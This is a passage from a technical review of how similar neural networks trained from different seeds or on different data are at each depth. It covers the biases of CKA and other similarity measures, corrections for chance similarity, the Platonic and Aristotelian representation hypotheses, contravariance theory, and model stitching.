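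*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows how much a network's features can change while its predictions stay nearly the same. A trained ViT-S and a larger transformer, ViT-B, were alike in the early blocks and much less so in the middle and late ones. The researchers gradually changed the weights of ViT-S to make its features more like ViT-B's, while holding its predictions on a set of pictures nearly fixed. Average CKA over all depths rose from 0.78 to 0.96, mostly because the middle and late blocks became more alike, and ViT-S kept 96% of its original predictions on those pictures.

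The two networks could therefore have had matching representations at every depth and still given almost the same answers, but ordinary training didn't produce that match. But the experiment constrained the predictions only on the chosen pictures, so the altered network may differ more from the original on other pictures.

Disagreement between two networks trained from different seeds shows that training didn't determine the features, but not that they are useless for other tasks. A new task that divides a training category more finely, such as telling cat breeds apart after training on "cat", relies on the arrangement of features that varies between seeds, but either network's arrangement might still work well for it.

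### Three measures on the same networks

Kapoor and colleagues published the broadest of these comparisons at NeurIPS in 2025. They trained pairs of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG16 and VGG19 on ImageNet from different seeds, and repeated the main tests on CIFAR-100. They aligned the two networks at each layer by pairing units, by the best rotation and by linear regression, and reported the correlation between the aligned activities.

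Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth under all three measures. Regression, which also allows a layer's directions to stretch or shrink, gave only slightly higher scores than rotation. Networks with different seeds therefore differ mainly in how their features are spread over the units.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the alignment of deep layers stays above 0.5. That can't be true when single units are paired, because the lowest scores for that method in the four ImageNet networks were between 0.20 and 0.29. For rotation and regression, an alignment above 0.5 means that even the deepest layers have much in common.

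Even untrained networks with random weights agree to some extent, because they compute simple functions of the same picture, and this baseline agreement is strongest near the input. Training raised agreement, measured by the average rotation score, by 145% in the lower half of the networks and by 494% in the upper half. Deep layers still agree less than early ones after training, although their agreement grew proportionally more.

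When Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activity, unit-pairing scores fell in every convolutional layer of the four ImageNet networks. The original scores were 10% to 202% higher than the rotated ones in ResNet-18 and 42% to 90% higher in VGG19. Wang and colleagues had found almost no small groups of matching units, probably because they used an all-or-nothing threshold, which excludes partial matches that would still raise a correlation.

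The pattern was similar in ResNet-50s trained without labels, using MoCo. Agreement declined with depth, and random rotation lowered the average unit-pairing score by about 15%. In vision transformers, agreement also declined with depth, but rotation made no difference, so the transformers did not tend to put the same feature on a single unit.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest a reason based on the step in convolutional networks that replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves no unit with negative activity. Most rotations would make some activities negative, and the only ones guaranteed not to are those that just reorder the units. Transformers use a smoother function that lets some negative values through, so their features can spread over units more freely.

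They next tested the ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and pictures with the texture of one object on the shape of another. The early layers of networks trained from different seeds agreed about as well on these as on ordinary photographs, but the deeper layers agreed less. Agreement also tended to be higher on the sets that the networks classified more accurately, a relationship that was weak in the early layers and became stronger with depth.

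The networks in this test had all trained on the same kind of photograph, so the result reflects the effect of unfamiliar pictures, not of different training data. It suggests that the agreement between deep layers holds mainly for the kinds of picture the networks trained on. Kapoor and colleagues infer that fine-tuning only the later layers might be enough to adapt a network to unfamiliar pictures. But two networks can agree in their early layers and both respond badly to noise, and when Lee and colleagues adapted networks to noisy and blurred pictures, fine-tuning the first block worked best.

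Two limitations affect the study's exact figures. Kapoor and colleagues computed their error bars by splitting the pictures into five parts, so the bars don't show how much the scores would vary with other seeds. Using only the centre of each channel may miss features that two networks detect in slightly different places. Using a random position instead gave almost the same scores, but it has the same problem.

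### Networks trained on different data

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, then used CKA to compare the same layer in different networks. They ran the comparison separately on test images from each dataset. The two groups had similar representations in their early layers but not in their later ones. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so training, and not only the shared design, made the early layers alike.

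We would expect this pattern if early features are general and late features specific, but the test is fairly mild. Both datasets consist of colour photographs 32 pixels wide, so we can't conclude much about more unusual pictures from the similarity of the early layers. One dataset also has ten categories and the other a hundred, so some of the difference in the late layers may come from having to make finer distinctions rather than from the kinds of object in the pictures.

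To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the categories, Mehrer and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two halves with the same ten categories but no pictures in common. They trained pairs of networks from the same seed, one on each half. Agreement within these pairs fell with depth about as much as it did between networks trained on the same pictures from different seeds.

Replacing every training picture had roughly the same effect as changing the seed, so the features of a late layer don't seem to depend much on which particular pictures a network has seen. Guth and Ménard's comparison of mixing weights also found that networks trained on different categories were less similar at greater depth. Together, these results suggest that late layers depend more on the categories than on the individual pictures, though the three studies used different measures and none tested both effects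 at the scale of ImageNet.

### When the agreement forms

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of a single network during training with that layer's final state. They found that earlier layers generally settled before later ones, except at the very top. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of networks after each epoch, or pass through the training pictures. Most of the eventual agreement between the networks appeared by the end of the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The earliest layers changed little, and in some cases their agreement fell slightly with training.

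Two networks could agree early in training simply because they change in the same way at the same rate. Kapoor and colleagues therefore also compared partly trained networks with a fully trained one, and most of the agreement was again present after one epoch.

They conclude that the agreement comes from the pictures, the network's design and the early dynamics of training, not from the final solution to the task. They present this as a challenge to the contravariance principle, the idea that a hard task leaves networks few ways to succeed and so forces them to converge. *Contravariance Theory* has since developed that idea for minimal solutions to hard tasks.

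The timing doesn't rule out that the labels had an influence, because one epoch of ImageNet contains about 1.28 million labelled pictures, from which a network can learn a lot about the categories. The MoCo networks are better evidence against such an influence, because they had no labels and still reached most of their agreement within the first epoch. But MoCo has its own training objective, and Kapoor and colleagues didn't determine when during the first epoch the agreement appeared.

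Mehrer and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between seeds in the last layer of All-CNN-C was high after one epoch, then declined and levelled off after about 50 epochs. Agreement and accuracy had a correlation of −0.91 over training. Kapoor and colleagues mostly saw a plateau, with slight declines in some networks.

The amount of training explains part of this, since an epoch of ImageNet contains about 26 times as many pictures as an epoch of CIFAR-10. It can't explain all of it, because Kapoor and colleagues saw much the same plateau on CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10. However, they followed their convolutional networks for only ten epochs, so they could have missed a slow decline. The measures also differ. Mehrer and colleagues used correlation distance, which at the end of training showed much larger differences between seeds than Euclidean distance did.

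Both studies show that accuracy keeps rising after networks trained from different seeds have stopped becoming more alike. Mehrer and colleagues also found that each network remained more similar to its earlier self than to the other networks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes a similar effect in 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. After 10,000 updates of the same further training, average accuracy was 98.6% in one group and 98.5% in the other, but the difference between their representations was still clearly above zero. The networks in each pair also gave different answers for 2.7% of pictures.

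### A steady fall or a dip in the middle

These studies agree that seeds are most alike near the input, but not about what happens near the output.

| Study | Networks | Highest layer compared | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergent Learning* | AlexNet | fifth convolutional layer | lowest at layer four, then a partial recovery |
| Wang and colleagues | VGG and ResNet | near the output | almost no agreement in the middle, sometimes a recovery |
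| Morcos and colleagues | convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | output | fall, then a recovery in the last two layers |
| Mehrer and colleagues | AlexNet | layer that feeds the classifier | lowest at fc6, then a recovery |
| Mehrer and colleagues | All-CNN-C | last convolutional layer | steady fall |
| Kapoor and colleagues | ResNets, VGGs and transformers | last convolutional layer or transformer block | steady fall |

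Part of the disagreement arises because the comparisons stop at different layers. In AlexNet, Mehrer and colleagues found the recovery only above fc6, so a comparison limited to convolutional layers would have missed it. The same may be true of the VGG networks of Kapoor and colleagues, which also have fully connected layers at the top. This explanation doesn't apply to ResNets, whose last convolutional layer lies just below the classifier.

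For ResNets, how each study treats position may matter more. Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel's activity over the whole picture, while Kapoor and colleagues used the activity at a single position. Suppose two networks both have a channel that detects dogs, but one responds most strongly at the head and the other at the body. Their averages would agree well, but their activity at the centre might not. This is more likely to matter in late layers, where a channel can respond to a whole object.

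A measure that weights all directions equally can also hide a recovery in similarity. Using projection-weighted CCA, Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds became more alike in the last two layers. Unweighted CCA on the same networks did not show this increase, probably because the directions that separate the categories dominate the activity near the output and unweighted CCA gives them no more weight than the rest.

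AlexNet may have recovered when All-CNN-C didn't because it was trained on more categories. Mehrer and colleagues tested both networks on ten broad categories. All-CNN-C had learned only those ten, so nothing in its training fixed how it arranged pictures within "dog". AlexNet had learned to tell 118 kinds of dog apart, so its labels also constrained how it arranged the dogs. AlexNet was also trained with dropout, which had increased agreement in All-CNN-C. Mehrer and colleagues didn't test these explanations against each other. A simple test would be to train All-CNN-C on ten broad categories and then on finer divisions of the same pictures.

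How well the networks have learned their task matters too. Wang and colleagues argue that accurate outputs force the top layers to agree. If they are right, less accurate networks should show less recovery in agreement. Kapoor and colleagues trained their transformers for only 25 epochs, which may be one reason agreement kept falling up to the last block.

Given these differences, agreement could fall steadily with depth and still recover in the last one or two layers. The differences don't explain the partial recovery in *Convergent Learning* between the fourth and fifth convolutional layers, well below the output. When Mehrer and colleagues compared distances between pictures instead of single units, they found the lowest agreement in AlexNet at fc6, two layers above the fourth convolutional layer. The layer with the lowest agreement therefore depends on the measure as well as the network.

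## How much of the divergence at depth comes from the measure

If the choice of measure can decide where agreement is lowest, it might also create part of the fall in agreement with depth. A similarity score depends on how many units a layer has and how its activity spreads over different directions. Both change from layer to layer, so two networks could be equally alike at every depth and still have scores that rise or fall with depth. Researchers have quantified several such effects, and some hide divergence at depth instead of exaggerating it.

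### Chance similarity in wide layers

Uncorrected CKA gives unrelated layers a positive score, which grows with the number of units. To see why, suppose $X$ and $Y$ are tables with $n$ rows (pictures) and $p$ columns (units), filled with independent random numbers that have mean zero and variance one. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$. Each of these $p^2$ entries is a sum of $n$ random products and has an expected square of $n$, so the numerator is about $np^2$.

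The denominator depends on $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$. The table $X^\top X$ has $p$ diagonal entries close to $n$, and nearly $p^2$ other entries with an expected square of $n$, so

$$\|X^\top X\|_F^2 \approx pn^2 + p^2n = pn(n+p).$$

The same is true of $Y$, which gives

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{pn(n+p)} = \frac{p}{n+p}.$$

With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated layers score about 0.09 if they have 100 units each and 0.91 if they have 10,000. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote a slightly more exact formula that also covers layers of different widths. They confirmed the effect by comparing a random 1,024-by-1,024 table with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns.

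The bias also raises the scores of layers that do have something in common. If two layers would score $s$ with unlimited pictures, and what they share is spread evenly over the units, the same calculation gives a measured score of about $(ns+p)/(n+p)$. The table applies this to an imaginary network whose layers all have a true score of 0.5. The researcher flattens the first three layers but not the fourth.

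| Layer | Units | Chance score, 1,000 pictures | Measured score, 1,000 pictures | Chance score, 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 channels, 32×32 positions | 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 32 channels, 16×16 positions | 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 64 channels, 8×8 positions | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 64 channels, averaged over positions | 64 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The measured score falls from 0.97 to 0.53 even though the similarity never changes. Averaging each channel over its positions instead can reverse this trend. In VGG16, the score expected by chance with 1,000 pictures would rise from 0.06 to 0.34 as the number of channels grows from 64 to 512.

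Real units are not independent, which weakens the effect. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact chance level for any two layers. If someone shuffles the pictures in one table at random, so that its rows no longer correspond to those of the other, the average CKA over all shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

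where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along a layer's main directions. $D$ is called the effective dimension. It equals 20 when the activity varies equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others. For the random tables above, $D$ is about $np/(n+p)$, which leads back to the earlier result. But neighbouring positions in an early channel respond alike to most photographs, so a layer with 16,384 units might have an effective dimension of only 20. With 1,000 pictures its chance score would then be 0.02, not 0.94.

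The slope of the bias therefore depends on how the effective dimension changes with depth, and Murphy and colleagues' results offer some evidence about this. They compared each layer of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. Uncorrected CKA rose across the layers, even when they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. The brain recordings were the same for every layer, so by Shi and colleagues' formula the networks' effective dimension must have risen with depth. In networks like these, the bias raises CKA more in late layers than in early ones, which hides some of the divergence at depth.

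There are two ways to remove the bias. The first, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal of $XX^\top$, which is the source of the bias. The diagonal entries compare each picture with itself, so they are always positive in both networks, even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Debiased CKA also adjusts the centring to match, so unrelated layers score zero on average. With this correction, Murphy and colleagues found slight agreement between the networks and one kind of brain recording, and none with the other.

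The second method works for any similarity measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the pictures many times, recompute the score $s$ each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right).$$

For a layer with 10,000 independent units, 1,000 pictures and a true score of 0.5, the measured score is about 0.955 and the chance level is 0.909. Using the chance level as the threshold gives $0.0455/0.0909 = 0.5$, the true score. Shuffling also leaves each network's table intact, so it accounts for correlated units.

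Chance similarity can't explain the two broadest findings that agreement falls with depth. Mehrer and colleagues correlated the distances between pictures in one network with those in another. Shuffling the pictures in one network makes this correlation zero on average, however many units a layer has. Kapoor and colleagues tested their rotations and regressions on pictures they hadn't used for fitting, where chance matches from the fitting don't improve the score. But their method could make the fall look steeper than it is, because a rotation fitted to too few pictures does badly on new ones, and deep layers have more channels to fit.

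The CKA comparisons of Kornblith and colleagues are more vulnerable to this bias, but untrained networks with just as many units scored much lower in the same comparisons, so width alone can't have produced the high scores in early layers. Debiased CKA is no longer unusual in layer-by-layer work. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), by Chun, Canatar and colleagues, cites two studies from 2021 that already used it.

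### Too few units

Chun and colleagues studied an error in the other direction. Debiased CKA comes out too low when a researcher records only some of a layer's units. If the researcher records $q_X$ units of one representation and $q_Y$ of the other, then approximately

$$\text{measured} = \frac{\text{true}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the effective dimension of the full representation with unlimited pictures. Suppose two representations are identical and the researcher records 200 units of each. The score is 0.96 if the effective dimension is 10, but only 0.40 if it is 300.

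The problem is severe for brain recordings, which capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so the error arises only if they sample units to save memory. Where the effective dimension rises with depth, sampling exaggerates the fall in agreement. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Masarczyk and colleagues, where activations in the last layers varied along only about ten directions, sampling would lower the measured agreement more in the middle layers than in the last ones, and agreement could falsely appear to recover near the output.

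The formula may also help explain why wider networks are more similar to each other. One can think of a network's units as a limited sample of the features that a very wide network would learn. If those features have an effective dimension of 100, two networks sampling them would score 0.39 with 64 units each and 0.82 with 448. This fits the results of Morcos and colleagues and of Kornblith and colleagues, including the finding that early layers need fewer channels before their similarity stops rising, provided early layers have a lower effective dimension. Chun and colleagues don't make this argument, and trained units are not a random sample. If the argument is right, though, two ordinary networks differ at depth partly because each has room for only some of the features that both could have learned.

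Chun and colleagues derived an estimator that corrects for the limited number of both pictures and units. They used it to compare brains with each other and with networks, and to track how categories become easier to separate across layers. No one seems to have published a curve of its values for networks trained from different seeds.

### Similarity inherited from the pictures

Two photographs of a bright sky have similar pixels, so they produce similar activity in the first layer of almost any network, trained or not. Two networks can therefore represent the same pictures as similar without having learned anything in common. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. CKA between their first layers was 0.99, while the trained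 network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95.

To correct for this, they compute a table $K^0$ of how similar the pictures are as pixels. They then find the multiple of it that best fits the network's own table $K$, and subtract it:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0.$$

As expected, CKA between the remainders was higher for the trained pair (0.72) than for the random pair (0.43). The example used only 20 pictures, so chance similarity probably also contributed to the uncorrected scores.

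In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, block by block, and counted how many pairs were clearly more alike than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the trained weights or shuffling those weights.

| Block | CKA, against noisy weights | CKA, against shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, against noisy weights | Corrected CKA, against shuffled weights |
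|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This artefact inflates the similarity scores of early layers and so exaggerates the fall with depth. After the correction, trained networks still agree in their early layers, and the agreement extends to the fourth block of eight, further than plain CKA could detect. We would expect the sharp change after that if late layers are specific to their training data, since one network had trained on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. The late layers may still have something in common, because a pair of random networks can also get a high score there, and the result shows only that the trained pairs didn't score higher.

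Inherited similarity may not be an error. If two networks both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, their first layers really are alike. The correction matters when the question is what the networks learned, but it may remove too much, because a learned feature can also follow pixel similarity. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones, as Kapoor and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Cui and colleagues also applied their correction to five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Each layer's closest match in another network was still the corresponding layer. However, they don't discuss how far the corrected score of matching layers falls with depth.

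### Dominant directions and outlying pictures

CKA multiplies the variances of the directions it compares, so a single large direction can decide the score. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance $v$, and each also has $p$ directions with variance one that are unrelated to anything in the other network. With plenty of pictures,

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{v^2}{v^2+p}.$$

A few unusual pictures can create such a direction. If a fraction $f$ of the pictures lies a distance $c$ away from the rest, the variance along that direction is $v = f(1-f)c^2$. With $p = 100$, two ordinary pictures are typically about 14 apart. If one picture in a thousand lies 100 away from the others in both networks, $v$ is about 10 and CKA is 0.5, even though the networks represent the other 999 pictures differently. At a distance of 200, CKA is 0.94.

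An outlier can also make similar networks look different. If the two networks are identical except that one places this picture 200 away, CKA falls to 0.24.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that this sensitivity allows deliberate manipulation. Moving a subset of the pictures changes the score, often with little effect on what the network does. According to Klabunde and colleagues, they could even alter several layers to get CKA scores chosen in advance, while the networks' behaviour hardly changed. So a CKA curve alone can't establish whether two networks work in the same way at some depth.

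Ordinary training moves subsets of pictures apart even though it doesn't aim for particular CKA scores, because that is how a classifier separates categories. In the example above, if a tenth of the pictures are in one category, a distance of 10.5 between that category and the rest is enough for a CKA of 0.5, and 10.5 is less than the typical distance between two ordinary pictures. Late layers separate categories most, so CKA can make the late layers of different networks look alike, and hide divergence at depth, even if the networks arrange the pictures within each category differently. However, Kornblith and colleagues found similar CKA scores within single categories, which suggests that category separation alone didn't explain the agreement in their CIFAR-10 networks.

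CCA-based measures tend to overstate the differences between networks because they give small directions too much weight. Ding and colleagues used projection-weighted CCA to compare BERT language networks trained from different seeds. Layer seven of one network was more similar to every other layer of its own network than to layer seven of the other. They suggest that the seed mainly adds noise to small directions, and that this noise is passed between layers of the same network. If the same is true of image networks, early CCA-based comparisons overstated how much networks trained from different seeds diverge at depth.

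The Procrustes distance falls between these extremes, which is a reason to trust it more. But Ding and colleagues' tests on images don't clearly favour it over CKA. Across the layers of ResNet-14s trained on CIFAR-10 from five seeds, the rank correlation between two layers' distance and their difference in probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.49 for Procrustes and 0.51 for CKA. For probes on house numbers, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.37.

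They also tried to predict how 100 of these networks, which differed only in seed, would vary in accuracy on damaged pictures. Averaged over layers and 19 kinds of damage, the correlation was 0.06 for the Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. The networks' accuracies may have varied too little for any measure to predict them well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that networks whose late layers look different will behave differently on unfamiliar pictures.

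The best way to keep a few dominant directions from skewing the result is to use several measures that weigh directions differently. The fall in similarity with depth holds up under this check, because Kapoor and colleagues found it by pairing units, by rotation and by regression.

### The choice of test pictures

Correcting for units or directions does not help if the pictures are unrepresentative. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets, using one late layer from each. The researchers computed CKA for every pair of networks on every dataset, then checked whether the pairs that scored highest on one dataset also scored highest on another.

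How consistent the networks' relative similarities were between datasets depended mostly on how the networks were trained. They were most consistent for networks trained without labels and varied more for networks trained on categories or captions. Network size and design mattered much less. Similarity scores changed most for pairs of networks with middling average scores, and changed little for pairs with very high or very low averages.

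Most depth curves come from networks trained to classify pictures, and the late layers of these networks often get middling scores. Ciernik and colleagues found that the choice of test pictures matters most under these conditions, although the networks in their pairs differed in much more than the seed. They didn't compare early layers with late ones, so their results don't show whether the choice of pictures changes the slope of the curve.

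Kapoor and colleagues' altered pictures lowered agreement mainly in the deeper layers, which suggests that the measured fall in agreement with depth depends partly on the pictures used. Researchers usually test networks on pictures much like the training set, which probably makes the fall look smaller than it would be on unfamiliar ones. No formula corrects for this, and the only remedy is to repeat the comparison with several sets of pictures.

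### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

In 2026, a dispute about a much larger claim tested several of these corrections. The claim was the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and two other researchers proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The evidence was that the larger a language network was, the more closely its similarities between captions matched a vision network's similarities between the corresponding pictures.

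Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued that two artefacts could produce this trend. Larger networks have wider layers, which raises chance similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs to search raises the best score by chance.

They recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of a vision network and a language network, using 1,024 captioned pictures. They calibrated the highest score for each pair by shuffling the pictures and repeating the whole search. After calibration, the correlation with the language network's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance.

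The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability, by contrast, stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of each picture's ten nearest neighbours that two networks share. For $k$ neighbours among $n$ pictures, its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 here, however wide the layers are. Based on this contrast between measures, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

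Shi and colleagues re-examined this contrast in October 2026 and found that the calibration itself could remove the trend. When researchers calibrate the highest score among many layers, the threshold depends on the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that matches best. For example, suppose a small network's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger network has a better match, 0.35, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension and raises the threshold to 0.20, so its calibrated score is only 0.19.

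They measured the correlation between CKA and the size of the language network in four families of language networks.

| Family | Highest score, uncorrected | Highest score, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues chose a fixed layer in advance, either halfway up or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question, which seems right. Their evidence is limited because two of the families have only three sizes each. The trends also depended on how the activity was prepared. At the halfway layer in BLOOMZ, the trends for both CKA and neighbour overlap reversed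 when the researchers stopped clipping extreme values.

Neighbour overlap has a weakness too, because it depends on the number of pictures. With more pictures, each picture's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so overlap requires the networks to match on finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion.

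This dispute concerns the size of networks, not the position of a layer within them. A depth curve compares corresponding layers without searching for the highest score, so the main objection to calibration doesn't apply to it. The distinction between neighbours and overall arrangement could still matter a great deal. If the Aristotelian hypothesis holds for networks that differ only in seed, each picture should have similar nearest neighbours in their late layers, even where the distances differ. Mehrer and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt this, because a picture's nearest neighbours in a late layer will mostly belong to its own category, and they found that distances within categories differed between seeds.

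Shi and colleagues also investigated why two training runs end up with different distances. The next layer's weights can undo any stretching of a layer's features, so the random starting weights may determine how much stretching remains after training. They demonstrated this with a linear autoencoder. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely in CKA, distances or neighbours, however many examples they used. With the penalty, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

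More data therefore can't always remove a difference between seeds, even one that doesn't affect the output. But in ordinary image networks, stretching seems to account for little of the divergence, since Kapoor and colleagues got only slightly higher scores from regression than from rotation.

### Whether hard tasks make the measure unimportant

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, summer 2026) suggests that much of this concern about measures is unnecessary. It considers two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task without redundant units, and proves that if a linear map matches them at two adjacent layers, their individual units must match as well. Strict and lenient measures would then agree, and the paper calls the search for the right measure "a bit moot".

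The proof depends on the step between layers that replaces negative sums with zero. When a unit's input rises past zero, the unit switches on and its output bends sharply. A linear map can stretch or rotate these outputs but can't remove a bend. If a linear map matches the networks both before and after the step, their bends must occur at the same places, so the same units must be switching on.

The guarantee covers only the units that the task requires. If solving the task to a given standard takes at least $m$ of a layer's $d$ units, at least a share $m/d$ of the units must match. For a layer with 512 units, of which the task needs 300, that is 59%. A second theorem shows that if two such networks match at the top, the layers below must match too, apart from rare exceptions.

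The theorems don't show that measures agree for real image networks, where the linear match is far from perfect. In the deepest layers that Kapoor and colleagues compared, pairing single units gave much lower scores than rotation or regression. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of their result that allows small errors, but the constants it needs are unknown for real networks. They also leave open whether trained networks come close enough to having no redundant units.

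CKA needs a further condition, as Yamins and Nayebi themselves point out, because it counts duplicates. Suppose two networks both detect two unrelated features that vary equally. One network has nine units for the first feature and one for the second, and the other network has the reverse. A linear map predicts either network perfectly from the other, but

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{9\times1 + 1\times9}{9^2+1^2} = \frac{18}{82} \approx 0.22.$$

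They recommend removing such redundancy before using CKA or RSA. So their theory supports using regression over uncorrected CKA more than it supports the view that the choice of measure doesn't matter.

The theory also doesn't explain the shape of the depth curve. It starts from agreement at the output and works back towards the input, and its error bound is multiplied by another factor at each layer. Unless those factors are small, the guarantee is weakest near the input, where networks agree best. The strong agreement there needs another explanation, such as the statistics of the images.

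Yamins and Nayebi highlight a choice that often gets little attention in depth studies, which is whether to measure a layer's activity before or after negative sums are set to zero. They reproduce a 2025 result by Thobani and colleagues, who compared networks similar to AlexNet trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks worked well just before this step and much less well just after it. They worked well again at the next layer's weighted sums, and the pattern repeated through the later layers. A curve that uses activity from before this step in some layers and after it in others will therefore show dips and recoveries unrelated to depth.

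A similar choice may explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no sign of shared single-unit features in vision transformers. Yamins and Nayebi argue that Kapoor's team measured the running total that each block adds to, where single units have no special role. They predict that matching units should exist inside the blocks. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

### Which findings about depth hold up

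The fall in agreement between seeds is probably real. Mehrer and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues both found it with methods that exclude chance similarity, and it appears both in measures that favour large directions and in those that treat directions more equally. Several remaining artefacts, such as categories that dominate CKA and test pictures that resemble the training set, would make the measured fall smaller than the true one. The size of the fall is much less certain, and a percentage for a late layer is hard to interpret without knowing which measure and pictures produced it.

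Strong agreement in early layers also remains, but part of it comes from the pixels and would exist without training. The figures from Cui and colleagues and from Kapoor and colleagues don't show how large that part is in a typical network.

The recovery in similarity near the output is harder to interpret. In small CIFAR-10 networks it is unlikely to be due to chance, because a layer that varies along ten directions has a chance score of about 0.001 with 10,000 pictures. But unweighted CCA didn't show the recovery, so it is best understood as agreement about the categories. The networks may keep diverging in how they arrange individual pictures.

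Cui and colleagues' comparison using corrected CKA supports the finding that networks trained on different data diverge more in late layers, but only as a test against random networks. Measuring how much of that divergence is due to the data would require applying the same correction to networks that differ only in seed and subtracting the divergence between them.

There also seems to be no published measurement of how neighbour overlap between seeds changes with depth. It would be easy to measure in existing networks by counting how many of each picture's nearest neighbours are the same across seeds at every layer. Repeating the count within single categories would test directly whether late layers share the fine arrangement of pictures that Mehrer and colleagues found to vary.

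## Joining the lower half of one network to the upper half of another

Stitching tests whether the differences between two layers matter to the layers above, which a similarity score can't show because it only compares the two layers' activity. A researcher joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small trained connection, then measures how accurately the combined network labels new pictures.

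### How stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Both halves stay frozen and only the connection learns. In convolutional networks the connection is usually a set of pointwise weights, which can reorder and mix A's channels but can't combine neighbouring positions. If $A_{\le\ell}(x)$ is A's activity at layer $\ell$ in response to picture $x$, and $B_{>\ell}$ stands for all of B's layers above $\ell$, the joined network computes

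$$J_\ell(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(M A_{\le\ell}(x) + b\big).$$

Training adjusts only the weights $M$ and offsets $b$, usually so that the joined network gives the right labels. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), call the joined network's error minus B's own error the stitching penalty. Without a connection, Lenc and Vedaldi's joined networks mislabelled more than 99% of pictures, because the channels of the two halves didn't correspond.

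Unlike the retrained layers in the 2014 transfer experiment, B's frozen layers can't make up for unsuitable features. Stitching is also a fairer test of early layers than a linear probe, because B's upper layers can further process the output of edge detectors.

A small penalty means that B can use what A computes, after a simple conversion, but not that A and B compute the same thing. The connection only has to produce activity that B's upper layers label correctly, and B's own lower layers might never produce activity like it.

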